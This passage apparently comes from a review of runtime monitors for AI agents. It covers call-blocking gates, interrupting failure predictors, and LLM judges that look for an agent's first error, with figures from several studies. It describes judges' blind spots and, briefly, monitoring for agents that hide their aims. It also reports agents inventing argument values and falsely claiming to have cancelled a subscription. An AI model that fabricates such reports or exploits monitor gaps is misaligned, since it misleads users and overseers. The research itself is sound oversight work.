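On DA-Code, more than half of the blocked calls would have run without an error. If only 5% of a better agent's calls were faulty, and the gate kept its SWE-bench values for $R$ and $F$, about 21% of the blocked calls would be faulty. The same gate therefore becomes less useful as the agent improves.

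The calculation assumes that the "false-veto rate" is the share of sound calls that the gate blocks. Grotov and Malykh define a false veto as blocking code that would succeed, but they don't give the rate's denominator. If the rate were the share of blocked calls that are sound, the gate on SWE-bench Verified would block only about 3% of sound calls while catching 72% of faulty ones. A detector that good would normally have an AUROC of at least 0.84, but theirs had 0.77 at best, so the first reading fits much better.

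The agent's second attempts also appear to have failed often. On SWE-bench Verified, the gate would let through 738 of every 1,000 calls, including 59 faulty ones, for an error rate of 8%, but the measured rate was 15%. If each blocked call led to one replacement, about 35% of the replacements must have failed, compared with about 7% on DA-Code. This is a rough estimate, because a blocked call changes what the agent does afterwards. But the higher failure rate may help explain why the gate did more harm on SWE-bench Verified.

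Some failing calls are useful, too. If the gate blocks a test that would expose a bug, the agent loses the information it needs to fix the bug.

### What the agent does with a warning

Agents recover more often when the warning names the faulty argument. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh tested this with the Latent Critic, their detector for arguments that the user never supplied. In both versions of the test, the detector blocked the call and the agent read that the system had blocked it because of a hallucination. In one version, the message also named the argument, such as `date`.

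| | No monitor | General message | Argument named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered after a block | – | 23.9% | 37.0% |
| Sound calls blocked | – | 9.4% | 2.9% |
| Supplied values that were correct | 49.7% | 66.1% | 69.8% |
| Required values that the agent supplied | 54.8% | 41.9% | 54.4% |
| Tasks completed | 16.4% | 20.3% | 22.1% |

With the general message, agents often made up another value for the same argument or changed a different argument. When they knew the date was the problem, they could ask the user for it. The rate of false blocks also fell. The detector was the same, so this was probably because the agents made different calls after the first block.

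Most agents still didn't recover, even when the argument was named. On a second collection of tasks, the recovery rates were 29.3% and 20.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. StateMirror's repair rate is much higher, at 95%, but its task is easier. A coding agent can find a missing file by listing a folder, whereas an agent with a missing date has to stop and ask somebody.

Acting on an accurate prediction of failure can still do harm if the agent handles the interruption badly. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict from part of a run whether the agent would fail. It predicted very well (AUROC 0.94). When it predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning.

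On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, these interruptions lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to between 35% and 39%. Qwen-3-8B lost two to seven points, and GLM-4.7 lost at most four.

Vasudev and colleagues explain such results with a simple formula. Let $p$ be the share of tasks that the agent fails without a monitor, $r$ the share of those failures that the monitor turns into successes, and $d$ the share of successes that it turns into failures. The change in the success rate is

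$$\Delta = p\,r - (1 - p)\,d$$

so the monitor helps only if $p > d/(r + d)$. In a pilot on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time. The monitor rescued about 12% of the failures and spoiled about 56% of the successes. The threshold was therefore $0.56/0.68 \approx 82\%$, and the formula gives a gain of 4.5 points. The best statistically clear gain in the full test was 2.8 points.

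The formula also gives a lower limit for the harm done by Grotov and Malykh's gate. Their agent failed 51% of the SWE-bench tasks without the gate. If the five-point loss is real, the gate made the agent fail at least 10% of the tasks it would otherwise have solved, and more if it also helped the agent solve any it would otherwise have failed.

Most of the harm in Vasudev and colleagues' tests seems to have come from the interruptions themselves. Qwen-3-8B answered 57% of the HotPotQA questions correctly without a monitor, 51% with the trained monitor, and 49% when the software interrupted it just as often but at random. Nearly all the harm occurred in the first two steps, when the agent often gave up a correct answer after the software undid its action.

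More detailed warnings did not reliably help. When the agent's own model explained the supposed problem, Qwen-3-8B did somewhat better than with the standard warning, but MiniMax-M2.1 fell to 24.7%. This seems to conflict with the Latent Critic's results. One likely reason is that the Latent Critic had detected a particular fault, while the model in this study had to explain a prediction that the run would fail and may have made up a cause.

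A safer use of such predictions is to let the agent finish several runs and pick the best. On HotPotQA, Vasudev and colleagues estimate that interrupting only runs that would fail could add 4.0 to 7.7 points, depending on the model, while always choosing the better of two finished runs could add 6.7 to 11.0. But finishing two runs takes twice as much computation, and it doesn't suit tasks with real effects, such as making payments, because choosing one run doesn't undo the other.

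### Can a judge find the error in the reasoning?

Monitors that look only at actions will often flag a consequence instead of the original mistake. Rahman and colleagues studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science, in which people had marked the first mistake. A language model then sorted 6,967 mistakes by type. Invalid actions were the most common type, but most of them followed from an earlier error. Failures mainly started with errors in reasoning and planning. An agent's next step was 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong after a wrong step than after a correct one.

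Two smaller collections show a similar pattern. In *From Anomalies to Failures* (2026), 39.6% of 391 labelled errors had spread from earlier ones and 33.2% were root errors. In *CUADebug* (2026), annotators traced 110 of 204 failed computer-use runs to how the agent reasoned about the task or controlled it. All these counts depend on how annotators define a root cause.

Language models are still poor at finding an agent's first mistake. Rahman and colleagues tested six leading models as judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. At best, they found 26.8% of first mistakes in software engineering and 32.3% in computer use. A monitor could be useful without naming the exact step, but the judges were also biased when they only had to say whether a run had failed. Some flagged too many sound runs, and others missed too many failures.

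Longer runs are harder to judge. On the longest quarter of the runs in *AgentProcessBench* (2026), judges' accuracy at finding the first error was 11 to 22 points lower. Judges also overlooked flaws in the agent's reasoning, such as repeating a failed action without changing the approach. They can miss errors in calls too. *BabelJudge* (2026) calls overlooking a wrong value "argument blindness".

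After Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a judge with only 4 billion parameters, on human-labeled runs, it found first mistakes more accurately than the six larger models. They then used Scout to choose among several finished runs of the same task.

| Tasks | Single attempt | Best run chosen by Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (computer use) | 81.8% | 90.2% |
| SWE-bench (software engineering) | 75.6% | 78.0% |
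| BixBench (biology data analysis) | 50.1% | 53.2% |

Scout had no training on the biology tasks, so some of its skill carried over to a new field. The results don't show what would happen if Scout interrupted an agent during a run.

It isn't clear how much reading the reasoning text helps a judge find ordinary mistakes. Mohammadi comes closest to testing this. One version of the judge, Qwen2.5-14B, read only the user's request and the agent's final reply, while the other read every step, including the thoughts, calls and results. The test included 200 planted faults that left the final reply unchanged, such as an invented product code or a refund without an eligibility check.

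The judge that read every step flagged all 200 and none of the 100 clean runs. The one that read only the reply flagged faulty runs exactly as often as their clean versions, so it detected nothing. This shows that a judge needs to see the steps, but the steps contained both thoughts and calls, so the experiment can't show which mattered. (Research on deliberate misbehaviour has found that monitors can do far better if they read the reasoning, but an agent that hides its aims is a different problem from one that makes mistakes.)

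The number of errors the judge caught also depended on its instructions. When it saw every step but was told to assess only the reply, it flagged 32 of the 50 invented product codes and 6 of the 50 calls to a wrong tool. When told to check each step, it flagged all 100 errors.

The perfect score is weak evidence about ordinary runs, because each planted fault broke a written procedure in one obvious place. Mohammadi also had a model carry out 60 support tasks by itself. The judge flagged 6 of the 13 runs that software had identified as faulty, and 4 of the other 47. Even in the planted test, it was weak at checking claims in text, catching 9 of 50 replies in which the agent invented a promise, such as saying it had cancelled a subscription.

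Base rates matter for judges too. A judge that raises no false alarms in 100 clean runs could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real runs were faulty, only 55% of the judge's alarms would be correct.

### Watching the arguments or the reasoning

The strongest reason to watch arguments is that they are the last thing software can check before an action takes effect. An agent's wrong belief about a customer's account doesn't harm the account until a call changes it. Arguments are also exact values, so a program can often compare them with the workspace or the conversation and identify exactly what is wrong. However, the environment would usually reject the errors a program can catch this way. StateMirror saved time and tokens, but it didn't help agents solve more tasks.

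Watching the reasoning could prevent more failures than watching the action arguments, because most decisive errors begin in the reasoning. A monitor could also stop the agent early, before many later steps depend on the mistake. But judges find reasoning errors slowly and miss most of them, and early interruptions did the most damage in Vasudev and colleagues' tests.

A monitor can use both the reasoning text and the action arguments by waiting for a call and then checking the belief that led to it. For example, before the shop's agent edits `src/payment/client.py`, the monitor could check which folder the program loads. This limits the slow checks to calls that matter.

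A monitor could reasonably use software to check every call against the schema, the workspace and the conversation, and block a call only when the software identifies a specific condition that is false. A judge would review the run before any payment, deletion or other change that is hard to reverse, and again before the agent marks the task as finished. Uncertainty scores would help decide where else to use the judge, but would not block calls. At the speed of Qwen3.7 Plus, three judge checks per run would take about a minute, compared with more than 16 minutes for checking all 56 steps.

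Nobody seems to have tested this combination, and it could miss some errors. If the shop's agent never opened the start-up code, nothing in its trajectory contradicts its belief about the old folder. A judge that reads only the trajectory would probably approve the edit, so the judge would also need permission to open files in the repository.
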